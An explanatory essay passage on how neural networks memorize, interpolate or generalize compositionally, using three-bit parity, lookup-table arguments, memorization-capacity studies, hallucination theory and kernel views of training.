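# Memorization, interpolation and compositional generalization in neural networks, and how each fails on unfamiliar inputs

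## Three ways a network can get an answer right

A trained neural network can get an answer right in three ways: memorization, interpolation and compositional generalization. A network that memorizes has stored the answer during training. One that interpolates derives the answer from similar questions in its training data. One that generalizes compositionally recombines parts and rules it has learned. All three methods give the same answers to familiar questions and can differ only on unfamiliar ones. Researchers therefore disagree about how far the successes of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will carry over to problems that nobody has posed before.

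### Networks, training and tests

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. What it computes depends on its weights, adjustable numbers that run into the billions in a large language model. Training is the process that sets them. A training program feeds examples through the network, compares each output with the desired one and condenses the mismatch into a single number, the loss. It then nudges every weight in whichever direction lowers the loss, and repeats. If f is the network, w its weights and ℓ the penalty for a wrong output on one example, training looks for weights that make

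L(w) = Σ ℓ(y, f_w(x))

small, where the sum runs over the training inputs x and their desired outputs y. After training, the weights normally stay fixed.

That sum covers only the training data. To find out how a network handles other inputs, researchers set aside part of their data before training, called the held-out or test set, and check the trained network on it. A network that does well on its training examples but badly on the held-out ones has mostly memorized.

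A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its basic training task is to predict the next token. Most language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one position in the text to another, and feed-forward layers transform the information at each position separately. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) gives a simple example, in which attention gathers the few bits that matter and the feed-forward layer computes a logical rule on them. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) stress in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that little can be inferred from the training task alone about the method a network uses. A network can improve its next-token predictions by storing text, by exploiting correlations or by computing something.

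### The three regimes

*Rote memorization* means storing particular training examples, as in a lookup table, which gives answers only for inputs that appeared in training. *Statistical interpolation* means using learned correlations to predict the answer to a new input from its similarity to training inputs. (Statisticians also use "interpolation" for a separate idea, fitting every training example exactly, which a lookup table does too.) *Compositional generalization* means applying learned rules or procedures to new combinations of known parts.

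*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) shows how to measure storage and generalization separately in one network. In the model, a fixed rule determines most of the training answers and a coin toss determines the rest. The memorization error is the share of coin-toss answers that the trained network gets wrong when tested on those same examples. Coin tosses follow no pattern, so the network can reduce this error only by storing the answers. The generalization error is the chance of a mistake on a new input whose answer follows the rule. A low generalization error shows that the network has done more than store examples, but not whether it interpolates or applies the rule. The new inputs come from the same source as the training inputs, so with enough training examples, similarity to them may be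 sufficient to get the answers right.

Telling those two apart requires less familiar inputs. The training data is drawn from a training distribution, which specifies the possible inputs and how often each occurs. An input is out of distribution if it is impossible or very rare under that distribution, but the term means little unless we specify how the input differs. Suppose a network trains on random sums of two four-digit numbers. A sum of two four-digit numbers that wasn't in the training data is new to the network but still in distribution. A sum of two nine-digit numbers is out of distribution in length, even though every digit in it is familiar.

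### A worked example: the parity of three bits

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. Suppose a network trains on seven of the eight three-bit patterns, leaving out 111, whose parity is 1. The table sorts the patterns by how many bits separate them from 111.

| Bits that differ from 111 | Patterns | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (withheld) | 111 | 1 |
| 1 | 110, 101, 011 | 0 |
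| 2 | 100, 010, 001 | 1 |
| 3 | 000 | 0 |

A lookup table made from the seven training examples has no row for 111. A Python dictionary would report an error if you looked it up. A neural network that had only stored the seven rows would still output an answer, but nothing in those rows would make that answer correct.

Similarity is worse than no guide at all here. The three nearest neighbours of 111 all have the answer 0, so a learner that copies the nearest example, or takes a vote among the nearest three, gives 0. Widening the vote does not help. Among the nearest five there are three zeros against two ones, and among all seven there are four zeros against three ones. Gray proves that no sensible weighting of the votes helps either. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the weights of patterns one, two and three bits away, none of them negative, with a nearer pattern never counting for less than a farther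 one. If votes for 1 count as positive and votes for 0 as negative, the total is

−3w₁ + 3w₂ − w₃.

Because w₁ is at least as large as w₂, the total cannot exceed zero. The same argument works whichever of the eight patterns we withhold, since flipping any single bit flips the parity.

The proof depends on measuring similarity by the number of differing bits. A different measure could place 111 next to 100, 010 and 001, for instance by grouping patterns with an odd number of ones, and the vote would then give the right answer. But as Gray points out, building such a measure already requires knowing the answer. This matters for real networks because they transform their inputs layer by layer. In a later layer, the correct answer may be easy to read off by similarity in the network's internal numbers because earlier layers have already done the necessary computation.

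The compositional route computes three-bit parity by applying the same two-bit operation, XOR, twice. The four training patterns that end in 0 contain the complete XOR table: 00 gives 0, 01 gives 1, 10 gives 1 and 11 gives 0. For the input 111, XOR of the first two bits gives 0, and XOR of that 0 with the remaining 1 gives 1, the correct answer. The training data covers each step separately, so only their combination is new.

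The seven training examples also fit a different rule, "answer 1 if exactly one bit is 1", which agrees with parity everywhere except on 111, where it gives 0. A wrong answer on 111 therefore would not prove that a network had interpolated, because it might have learned this other rule. A right answer would also be weak evidence, since a guess between two possible answers succeeds half the time. More withheld cases, longer strings or a look inside the network can distinguish these explanations. In the experiment that Gray built on this puzzle, small transformers also had indirect evidence about the missing answer, which is what makes it possible for them to favor one rule over the other.

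### How the regimes scale

The differences in storage are trivial for three-bit strings but become enormous as the strings lengthen. A full parity table for 50 bits has 2⁵⁰ rows, about a million billion. Using similarity saves little of this storage. *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines* (Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, 2005) studies learners that place bell-shaped zones of influence, all of one width, around stored examples and add up the contributions. To get parity right on every string of d bits, such a learner needs at least 2^(d−1) stored examples, half of all possible strings. With fewer, one common learner of this type may fit its training examples perfectly yet produce something close to the reverse of parity on test inputs. The rule stays the same length, because a program that reads one bit at a time and keeps a running XOR needs more steps for a longer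 string but no more instructions.

Parity is an extreme case, chosen because neighbouring inputs always have different answers. When a function changes gradually, as the price of a house does with its floor area, a modest number of examples covers the range and interpolation is the sensible method.

| Regime | What the network stores | How storage grows | On an unseen input | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
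| Rote memorization | Individual examples with their answers | In step with the number of cases | No stored answer applies | An arbitrary answer, or the stored answer to another question |
| Statistical interpolation | Correlations, or examples with a measure of similarity | With how often the answer changes between neighbouring inputs | An answer close to those of similar inputs | A plausible answer that misses a small but decisive difference |
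| Compositional generalization | Parts and the rules for combining them | With the number of parts and rules | The result of applying the rules step by step | A missing part, a wrong rule, or one slip that spoils the later steps |

### Where the scheme comes from

Versions of this division developed separately in philosophy, linguistics and machine learning, often under conflicting names. For example, linguists and cognitive scientists have long argued over whether people need one mechanism for regular past tenses such as "jumped" and another for exceptions such as "went".

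People have used the lookup table to challenge claims of machine intelligence since at least 1956, when Claude Shannon and John McCarthy noted that a large enough table of conversations could defeat Alan Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging typed messages. The best-known version is by the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagines that a team of programmers lists every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and in which at least one party's contributions make sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine searches the list for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge replies, it searches again for conversations that begin with everything typed so far. The machine would answer sensibly whatever the judge wrote, yet in Block's judgement it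 has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking when they drew up the list. Block concludes that whether behaviour counts as intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

Block considers the objection that such a machine could not be built, and makes a rough count. There are perhaps 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's conversation takes a hundred sentences, the list runs to 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that logical possibility is enough for an argument about the concept of intelligence, which seems right. But the count also shows that a network of any realistic size that converses sensibly on arbitrary subjects cannot be using a complete list, so it must have some way of covering many conversations with little storage. *Is It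 Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* makes a related argument that even adding up columns of numbers is too complex to do without the appropriate mental qualities. A full table for sums of twenty ten-digit numbers would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, whereas a person who has memorized the sums of single digits and the procedure for carrying can do any of them.

The best-known version in machine learning comes from François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles for testing AI systems on unfamiliar tasks. Chollet (2023), in *The missing rungs on the ladder to general AI*, arranges kinds of knowledge on a ladder and illustrates each rung with computer code for addition. The bottom rung is isolated facts, such as one function that returns 4 for two plus two and another that returns 5 for two plus three. The next is organized knowledge, a single function for "two plus x" that works through a list of cases.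 Chollet deliberately makes the list give 7 for two plus three, to show how such knowledge can be right in most places and wrong in one. The third rung is a generalizable model, a few lines of code that add any two whole numbers. The code combines the numbers bit by bit without carrying, which is the XOR operation again, works out the carries separately, shifts them one place to the left and repeats until no carries remain. The fourth rung is systems that can write such a function for a new problem from examples, and the top rung is systems that can do it from very few.

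Chollet also distinguishes two kinds of abstraction that correspond closely to interpolation and composition. The first uses a measure of distance to compare inputs with stored prototypes, as when a system recognizes a face because it resembles other faces. The second links operations together, as in a program that sorts any list. In 2023 Chollet considered transformers very good at the first kind and placed language models mostly at the level of organized knowledge. The ability to write new programs on the spot was, in Chollet's view, a "massive jump" away. The ladder does not depend on this assessment of 2023 models.

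Another of Chollet's analogies is harder to fit into the scheme. *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (October 2023) compares a language model to a continuous database whose entries are largely programs. The comparison begins with word2vec, a 2013 system that represented words as points in a high-dimensional space. Taking the point for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" led to a point near "queen", so one fixed shift acted as a small program for changing gender. On this account, large language models hold millions of far more elaborate programs of the same type. A request to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare retrieves one of them and supplies the poem as its input. Because the database is continuous, a request can also retrieve a point between programs learned in training, which sometimes yields something useful and sometimes an invention with no basis in fact.

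Under the definitions above, a fetched program is not a case of memorization, provided it gives correct answers for inputs that were absent from training. How the model selects a program from the store, which on Chollet's account happens by similarity, is a separate question from what the program does once selected. Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* is pessimistic about the second. It reports that a transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of sums becomes very accurate but keeps making occasional errors, because it estimates the result from nearby sums and never learns the exact procedure. The book attributes this to the design of the networks, which it considers a poor fit for step-by-step logic. As a general claim, that looks too strong, because Gray gives an explicit construction in which a single standard transformer block, with one attention layer and one feed-forward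 layer, computes any logical rule on three neighbouring bits exactly. So the design can accommodate exact rules, at least small ones, but it is an open question when training produces them.

A more recent view, circulated on AI safety forums, combines the table with the program. It describes a language model as an enormous collection of circuits, each a set of units and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation. The circuits are shallow, performing only a few steps in sequence, because a signal passes through a fixed number of layers for every token. The model selects relevant circuits much as one looks up entries in a table, and it can pass one circuit's output to another. Proponents use this view to explain why models seem to try one known strategy after another and seldom construct an elaborate plan. Critics on the same forums have replied that shallow circuits are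 very powerful when they can feed into each other. Every computer program runs on logic gates, which are the shallowest circuits possible. If the circuits in a language model do combine freely, this view describes how a network might carry out composition, and the word "table" is misleading.

The draft essay *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* uses the word even more loosely. Its thesis is about interpolation: a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks, so models should do much better at chess than at a variant with altered rules. The essay also accepts a modest form of composition, in which models manage a rare task by splitting it into common ones, such as multiplying 132 by 832 and naming the capital of Bolivia. Two people who both call language models lookup tables may therefore disagree about most practical questions.

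### Is everything a table?

Some people object that the distinction is meaningless, because any function with finitely many possible inputs can be written as a table. Three-bit parity needs only eight rows. A pocket calculator, or a language model that accepts texts up to some maximum length, could in principle be written as a very large table. If a rule and a table describe the same function, they argue, it is unclear what it means to say that a network uses one and not the other.

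Description length can help distinguish memorizing answers from computing them. A complete table of sums for pairs of ten-digit numbers has 10²⁰ entries, while the schoolbook method gives identical results with a hundred single-digit sums and a procedure for carrying. A physical system with room for the method but not the table must be using something like the method. Bengio and colleagues point out that parity has a very short description in an ordinary programming language, so a learner that favoured short programs could learn it from few examples, even if a learner that relied on similarity needed many. Description length can also serve as a measurement. Beckmann and Queloz note that estimates of a small network's internal complexity typically fall during grokking, when the network abruptly switches from memorizing its training data to answering held-out questions correctly.

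The other part of the answer is how the network behaves on withheld cases. The objection assumes a complete table, but training supplies one only in toy problems. The seven-row table and the parity rule differ on 111, the input the table leaves out. Block's machine is a poor model of a trained network for the same reason. Its programmers have filled in every row, so no judge could find a gap, while a network trained on a sample of cases has many gaps, and something has to determine its output there.

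Neither test is decisive on its own. On a small problem the table is about as short as the rule, and the "exactly one" rule shows that a few withheld cases can leave several explanations possible. The regimes can also overlap, since the schoolbook method relies on a memorized table of a hundred sums. The objection is right that calling a system a table is uninformative without saying how large the table is and what happens outside it.

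### One model, several methods

A network can use more than one of these methods. Farné and colleagues observe that a useful language model has to combine them, because storing every possible sum would be wasteful and no rule yields the name of the capital of France. Beckmann and Queloz likewise describe language models as containing a hierarchy of mechanisms, from verbatim recall through rough correlations to compact circuits that compute a principle, with the lower ones still active after the higher ones have formed. They recommend asking which mechanisms a given model uses for a given task, rather than where language models as a class belong in the hierarchy.

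A model may use different methods for different parts of a single task. To multiply 132 by 832, it could get the last digit from the memorized fact that two times two is four, and estimate from similar products that the result is about 110,000. The digits in between are harder to get by recall or estimation. A model that reliably produces 109,824, and does as well on products that weren't in its training data, very likely has some procedure for carrying.

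## Theory of memorization: how much weights can store and what happens on unseen facts

### Writing a table into weights

A neural network can store a lookup table in its weights. The most direct way is to give each training input its own unit. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and subtracts a threshold. A common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. In the earlier three-bit parity puzzle, with 111 withheld, a unit with weights +1, −1 and −1 and a threshold of zero outputs 1 for the pattern 100 and 0 for every other pattern. Its output is then multiplied by one more weight, which stores the answer for 100. Seven such units reproduce the seven training examples. All seven output 0 for 111, so the network also outputs 0, which is wrong.

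Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, give a more economical design, which stores n examples of d numbers each in 2n + d weights. It computes

f(x) = Σ wⱼ max(a·x − bⱼ, 0).

Here a·x is a weighted sum that turns each training input into a different number. For the bit strings, the weights 4, 2 and 1 work, turning 000 into 0, 001 into 1, and so on up to 110, which becomes 6. Each training input gets a unit whose threshold bⱼ lies just below its number. The lowest input switches on only its own unit, so we can choose that unit's output weight wⱼ to give the right answer. The next input switches on both that unit and its own. The first unit's weight is already fixed, so we choose the second unit's weight to make up the difference. Repeating this for each higher input fits any list of answers, whether or not they follow a pattern.

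The withheld pattern 111 becomes 7, which is larger than any stored number. The network outputs 4, which is not a valid parity, if the thresholds lie half a unit below the stored numbers, and 0 if they lie a full unit below. Both versions get all seven training examples right, so the output for 111 depends on an arbitrary choice made while building the table.

### The random-label experiment

This construction shows only that suitable weights exist. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether training would find them. They took CIFAR10, a collection of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and replaced every label with a random one. A standard image network with about 1.65 million weights still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but it scored 9.78% on test images, about what guessing would achieve. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100%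 in training and scored about 86% on the test images. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network learned 95.2% of the random labels. Training on random labels took only modestly longer than training on real ones.

Training error on random labels was almost zero, which contradicted a common explanation at the time for why large networks do well on new data. The explanation was that something kept them from fitting noise, perhaps the design of the network or regularization, a family of techniques that discourage complicated solutions. If that were true, random labels should have caused high training error, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out in restating the argument. Regularization also could not be the full explanation because the 86% on true labels came from a network trained without the usual forms of it.

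The result also undermined several classical bounds on test error, which depend on how well a class of models can fit random labels. If a class fits them perfectly, these bounds allow any test error.

The experiment does not show that networks memorize when the labels are real. In a further test, Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels. The networks fitted all the wrong labels and still beat chance on test images, though their accuracy fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. So a network can learn a pattern and store the exceptions to it at the same time.

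### Why the most accurate learner has to memorize

Storing exceptions looks like a waste of weights, or even a fault. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that it is often the best policy. Feldman's definition of memorization compares two training runs, one with a given example and one without it:

mem = Pr[correct on the example | trained with it] − Pr[correct on the example | trained without it].

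A value near 1 means the network gets the example right only because that example was in the training data. A value near 0 means the other examples were enough.

The argument concerns long-tailed data, in which a large share of the examples belong to individually rare kinds. Suppose a learner trains on 1,000 photographs of birds. Each of 100 unusual species makes up one photograph in a thousand, and each of 10,000 freak cases makes up one in a million. On average, about 37 of the unusual species and 10 of the freak cases will appear exactly once. Memorizing the name of one unusual species improves accuracy on future photographs by 0.1 percentage points, so memorizing all 37 improves it by 3.7 points. Memorizing the 10 freak cases improves it by practically nothing. But a learner that has seen each case only once cannot tell the two groups apart, so it has to memorize all 47 to be sure of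 gaining the 3.7 points.

Feldman proves a general version, in which the expected error is at least

best achievable error + τ × (number of once-seen examples the learner gets wrong).

The factor τ is the average true frequency of a case that has appeared exactly once. Feldman calculates it for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 possible cases under Zipf's law, where the k-th most common case is 1/k as frequent as the most common. About 17% of the examples then come from cases that appear only once. With ten equally common classes, a learner that fails to fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the roughly 15% that no learner could avoid.

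The result depends on the rare labels being hard to predict from the rest of the data, since otherwise the learner could use a rule instead of memorizing them. It also requires that storing one photograph of a species helps the learner label other photographs of that species. The benefit therefore comes from similarity to a stored example, so what Feldman calls memorization includes some interpolation in this report's terms. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument to new combinations of rare items that a model has memorized separately.

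Feldman also cites evidence from training methods that protect privacy by limiting the influence of any single example. On a standard set of house-number photographs, a network trained this way scored 82.7%, compared with 92.8% for a network trained normally. This fits the theory, but these methods also add noise to training, which could explain some of the gap.

### Measuring memorization in bits

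Feldman's definition requires retraining the network without the example, which is impractical for a large language model. Another common test is whether a model can reproduce a passage from its training data, but the model may have worked out the answer rather than stored it, as when it gives the correct value of 2¹⁰⁰.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two with a measure based on compression. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to encode the text with the model's help. If a model gives a text the probability p, the cost is −log₂ p bits. They compare the trained model with a reference model that represents the general pattern of the data, and define

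unintended memorization of x = H(x | reference) − H(x | reference and trained model),

where H is the length in bits of the shortest description. In practice, they estimate the second term from whichever of the two models predicts the text better. Suppose the reference model needs 100 bits for a sentence and the trained model needs 30. The trained model then holds 70 bits about that particular sentence. If the reference model also needs only 30, the figure is zero, however fluently the trained model recites the sentence. Morris and colleagues count what a model knows about the general pattern as generalization.

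One study measured the most a model can store by training small transformers on random data, which has no pattern to learn. Each example was a string of 64 tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. The models had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters (the weights and other adjustable numbers). They stored small datasets completely, but as the datasets grew, the total stored rose to a ceiling and stayed there. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the ceiling was about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 strings. Across models, it was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

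These figures are lower bounds, because better training might let the models store more. On ordinary text, the models memorized individual passages until their capacity was nearly full, then relied more on general patterns. Morris and colleagues connect this shift to grokking and double descent, in which test error rises and then falls again.

### Eight billion parameters against the training text

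Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is

8,000,000,000 × 3.6 ÷ 8 = 3.6 billion bytes, or 3.6 gigabytes.

The training text is estimated at about 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times the model's capacity. The 7-terabyte figure is probably too low, since it allows less than half a byte per token. The model can store about 0.002 bits per training token. Even if compression shrank the text tenfold, it would still be nearly 200 times the model's capacity.

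So the model cannot be a complete table of its training text. But 3.6 gigabytes could still hold 3,600 uncompressed books of a million characters each or, in principle, over three billion birthdays at about 8.5 bits each. Passages also vary widely around the average, and a model can hold a much-repeated text word for word. We therefore cannot tell from this calculation whether a particular answer came from storage.

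### How firm is the figure, and which facts get in?

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter depends on what a model stores and how long it trains. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest transformer that could recall a whole set of random facts in the form (Paris, capital of, France). They showed each network every fact up to 40,000 times. They also review Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier work on invented biographies, in which capacity halved when the model saw each fact 100 times instead of 1,000. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to small transformers trained on random labels. In a model with 8 billion parameters, each bit per parameter adds one gigabyte of capacity.

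| What the model stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| Random token strings (Morris and colleagues) | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Random facts, larger datasets (Basareh and colleagues) | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Invented biographies, 1,000 exposures (Allen-Zhu and Li) | about 2 |
| Invented biographies, 100 exposures (Allen-Zhu and Li) | about 1 |
| Random labels (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*) | 0.78 |

Every figure in the table leaves the 8-billion-parameter model far too small for its training text.

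Basareh and colleagues also report a seemingly contrary result. The network's width, the length of the list of numbers representing each token, needed to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts. However, each person or place in their data had its own row of adjustable numbers in an input table, which grew from 25% of all parameters in the smallest case to 99% in the largest. When all parameters were counted, storage levelled off at about two bits per parameter.

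Their experiments also show that networks can partly replace storage with rules. Some datasets had a regularity, for example that if A is B's sibling then B is A's sibling. Carefully tuned networks could store these facts with a smaller width than they needed for random facts. With less careful tuning, that advantage disappeared.

Estimates of how many parameters it would take to store real collections of facts remain uncertain. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses factual recall to estimate the undisclosed sizes of models, cites a figure of about 1 trillion parameters for all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database. Basareh and colleagues think better training could lower this figure, because the study that produced it stopped training well before its models had learned all they could.

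When a network can't store everything, it is less likely to store rare material. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied this in small networks that learned 32 tasks at once. They prove that the best network of a given width keeps the features with the highest utility, which is the frequency of a task multiplied by the feature's strength (how much it matters to that task). A feature of strength 0.5 in a task that makes up 1% of the data has a utility of 0.005, so the network drops it before a feature of strength 0.02 in a task that makes up half the data, which has a utility of 0.01.

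They also withheld a rare task for 1,280 training steps at a time and then reintroduced it in a burst. Small networks learned something from each burst, but training on the common tasks then overwrote it. Wide networks had already learned the common tasks well, so those tasks caused only weak updates, and what the networks learned about the rare task could build up. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when they added new tasks to the training text of language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the rare, complex tasks. These experiments tested tasks rather than single facts, but competition for space probably affects both.

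### What happens when the fact is missing

Unlike a Python dictionary, a language model has no built-in error message for a missing entry. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks a token. Training text contains many birthdays, so a model learns very well that a date follows a question about a birthday. If it has not stored the correct date, it can still produce one in the right form.

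In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call confident, made-up answers like these hallucinations.

### The argument from facts seen once

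Kalai and colleagues link the rate of these errors to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. They use an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birds in a sample are the only one of their species in it, the chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet in the sample is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training data concern people whose birthday appears once, about 20% of further statements will concern people whose birthday never appeared. A guess at one of those unseen birthdays has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong. The model may have stored every fact it saw once. Those facts are used only to estimate how common unseen facts are, and the predicted errors are on the unseen ones.

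The formal result covers "arbitrary facts", where each question has one correct answer drawn at random from a set of possible answers. With N training examples, it holds with at least 99% probability that

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of examples seen once and E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows. For birthdays E is 364. With s at 20% and 100 million examples, the guaranteed minimum is about 18%, less δ. With one million examples it is only about 8%, so the rule of thumb "20% seen once, 20% wrong" needs a lot of data.

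The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is zero if the statements to which the model gives more than a certain probability appear as often in its output as in the training text. Kalai and colleagues show that when δ is not zero, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would lower the training loss, so ordinary training pushes δ towards zero. To match its training text, the model has to give dates about as often as the text does, so it guesses when it lacks a person's dates.

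The result follows from a more general one about telling valid statements from errors. Any language model can serve as a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a high enough probability. The model's generation error rate is at least about twice this classifier's error rate. For birthdays that never appeared in training, no classifier can tell the true date from the false ones, so the model must make errors.

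The argument assumes that the training text contains no errors, that questions arrive with the same frequencies as in training, and that each fact can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues note that relaxing these assumptions should usually lead to more errors. Limited capacity also increases errors, since a model may fail to store a fact it has seen only once.

The first version of the argument, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not cover questions or the option of answering "I don't know". *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found in controlled simulations that the error rate rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once in training. Deliberately spoiling calibration by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples halved the error rate in some cases.

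### Objections and limits

The bound does not make invented facts inevitable. Kalai and colleagues apply it to base models, which have only been trained to predict text, and point out that a database that answers "I don't know" to everything outside its list would never invent anything. Later training can move a model toward this behavior, but in their view it falls short partly because most tests give no credit for "I don't know" answers, so a model that guesses scores higher.

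In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the same researchers had models answer each factual question twice and withhold the answer if the two attempts disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from 28% of questions to 9%, but it also cut correct answers from 71% to 61%. The method works because guesses vary, like the three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave, while stored facts tend to come out the same each time.

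The theory has a harder time explaining why language models have often invented references. Most publications are mentioned in many places, on personal websites and in other papers' bibliographies, so few should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues accept that the share of facts seen only once does not account for these errors, and suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than a database does.

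True facts are few compared with plausible falsehoods, and *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that a model with too little memory to store all the facts exactly will tend to accept many of those falsehoods as true, even if it saw every fact in training. If that is right, some hallucinations come from facts the model saw but could store only imprecisely, and more training data alone would not remove them.

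Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, find that even an uncalibrated model has this problem. In the setting of the 2023 paper, a model that gives any probability to statements outside its training data will, with high probability, sometimes produce false ones. But that setting assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and that true ones are rare. This is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but not for sums, because a model that has learned to add can produce any number of true statements that were not in its training text.

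## Theory of interpolation: prediction from similarity and its limits

### Three senses of one word

A model can use its stored training examples to answer new questions if it has some measure of which inputs are alike. This is called statistical interpolation, but researchers also use "interpolation" in two other senses. In statistics, a model interpolates if it fits every training answer exactly. In geometry, a new point counts as interpolation if it lies inside the convex hull of the data, which contains every weighted average of the data points. For dots on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

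The three-bit parity puzzle shows that these senses of interpolation are distinct. The network of seven ReLU units fits all seven training examples exactly but gets 111 wrong. A vote among the three nearest examples relies on similarity but does not fit the data. For 000, which is in the training set, two neighbours with the answer 1 outvote the stored 0. The input 111 lies outside the convex hull of the other seven patterns, because every corner of a cube lies outside the hull of the other corners. Saying that neural networks "only interpolate" can therefore mean three different things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

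### Predictions as weighted sums

The standard mathematical model of prediction from similarity is the kernel machine. A kernel K gives any two inputs a similarity score, and the machine predicts

f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + a_N K(x, x_N),

where x₁ to x_N are the training inputs and training sets the coefficients a. The learners with bell-shaped zones of influence that Bengio and colleagues studied are of this type.

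Neural networks have a kernel of their own. When training nudges the weights to change the output for one example, the outputs for other inputs move too. The gradient kernel measures how strongly two inputs are linked in this way:

K(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂w) · (∂f(x′)/∂w), summed over all weights w.

Two inputs that look nothing alike can score as similar if their outputs depend on the same weights. In 2020 Pedro Domingos proved that when a differentiable model learns by gradient descent in tiny steps, its final output equals its output before training plus a weighted sum of these similarity scores, or kernels, over the training examples, accumulated during training. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the formula to the random batches and larger steps used in practice. The extended formula holds for the average output, with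 an error about the size of the training step. The proof assumes smooth networks, which strictly speaking excludes those that use ReLU.

Domingos concluded that models trained by gradient descent are approximately kernel machines. This description fits models that learn an exact rule as well as models that interpolate, so it doesn't establish which of the two a network does. For example, take a model with a single weight, f(x) = wx, which starts at w = 0 and trains on one example, the input 1 with the answer 3. Training moves w to 3, so the model answers 15 for the input 5, which is correct if the rule is "multiply by three". The model's kernel is K(x, x′) = x · x′, so the same answer can be written as a sum over the one training example, 3 × K(5, 1) = 15.

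The formula is more informative when the kernel stays fixed throughout training. This happens in infinitely wide networks with suitably scaled random starting weights and tiny training steps, a limit called the neural tangent kernel regime, or the "lazy" regime because each weight barely moves. The network's design then fixes the measure of similarity before training begins, and training only finds the coefficients. Guo and colleagues note that the kernels of ordinary-width networks change with the data, and that these networks clearly outperform fixed-kernel versions of themselves. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, 2025) challenges the standard conclusion that hidden units never change even in the infinite limit. Theorems about the lazy regime describe an idealized interpolator and need experimental support before we apply them to real networks.

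### Why an exact fit need not harm prediction

Textbooks used to warn that a model with no training error would usually predict badly. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, tested this by varying the number of features in a simple model trained on 10,000 handwritten digits. Test error fell at first, then climbed to a peak at 10,000 features, where the model had just enough features to fit every example and had no predictive value. With more features, test error fell again and ended below its earlier minimum, a pattern called double descent. A two-layer neural network trained on 4,000 digits showed the same pattern. Its threshold for fitting every example was near 40,000 parameters, which is the number of examples multiplied by the ten digit classes.

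At the threshold, the model has barely enough freedom to fit the data, and the resulting curve swings wildly between data points. Beyond it, many curves fit, and training finds the one with the smallest coefficients, which tends to be the smoothest. In a demonstration with ten data points, the overall size of the coefficients fell from about 695 with 40 features to about 159 with 4,000.

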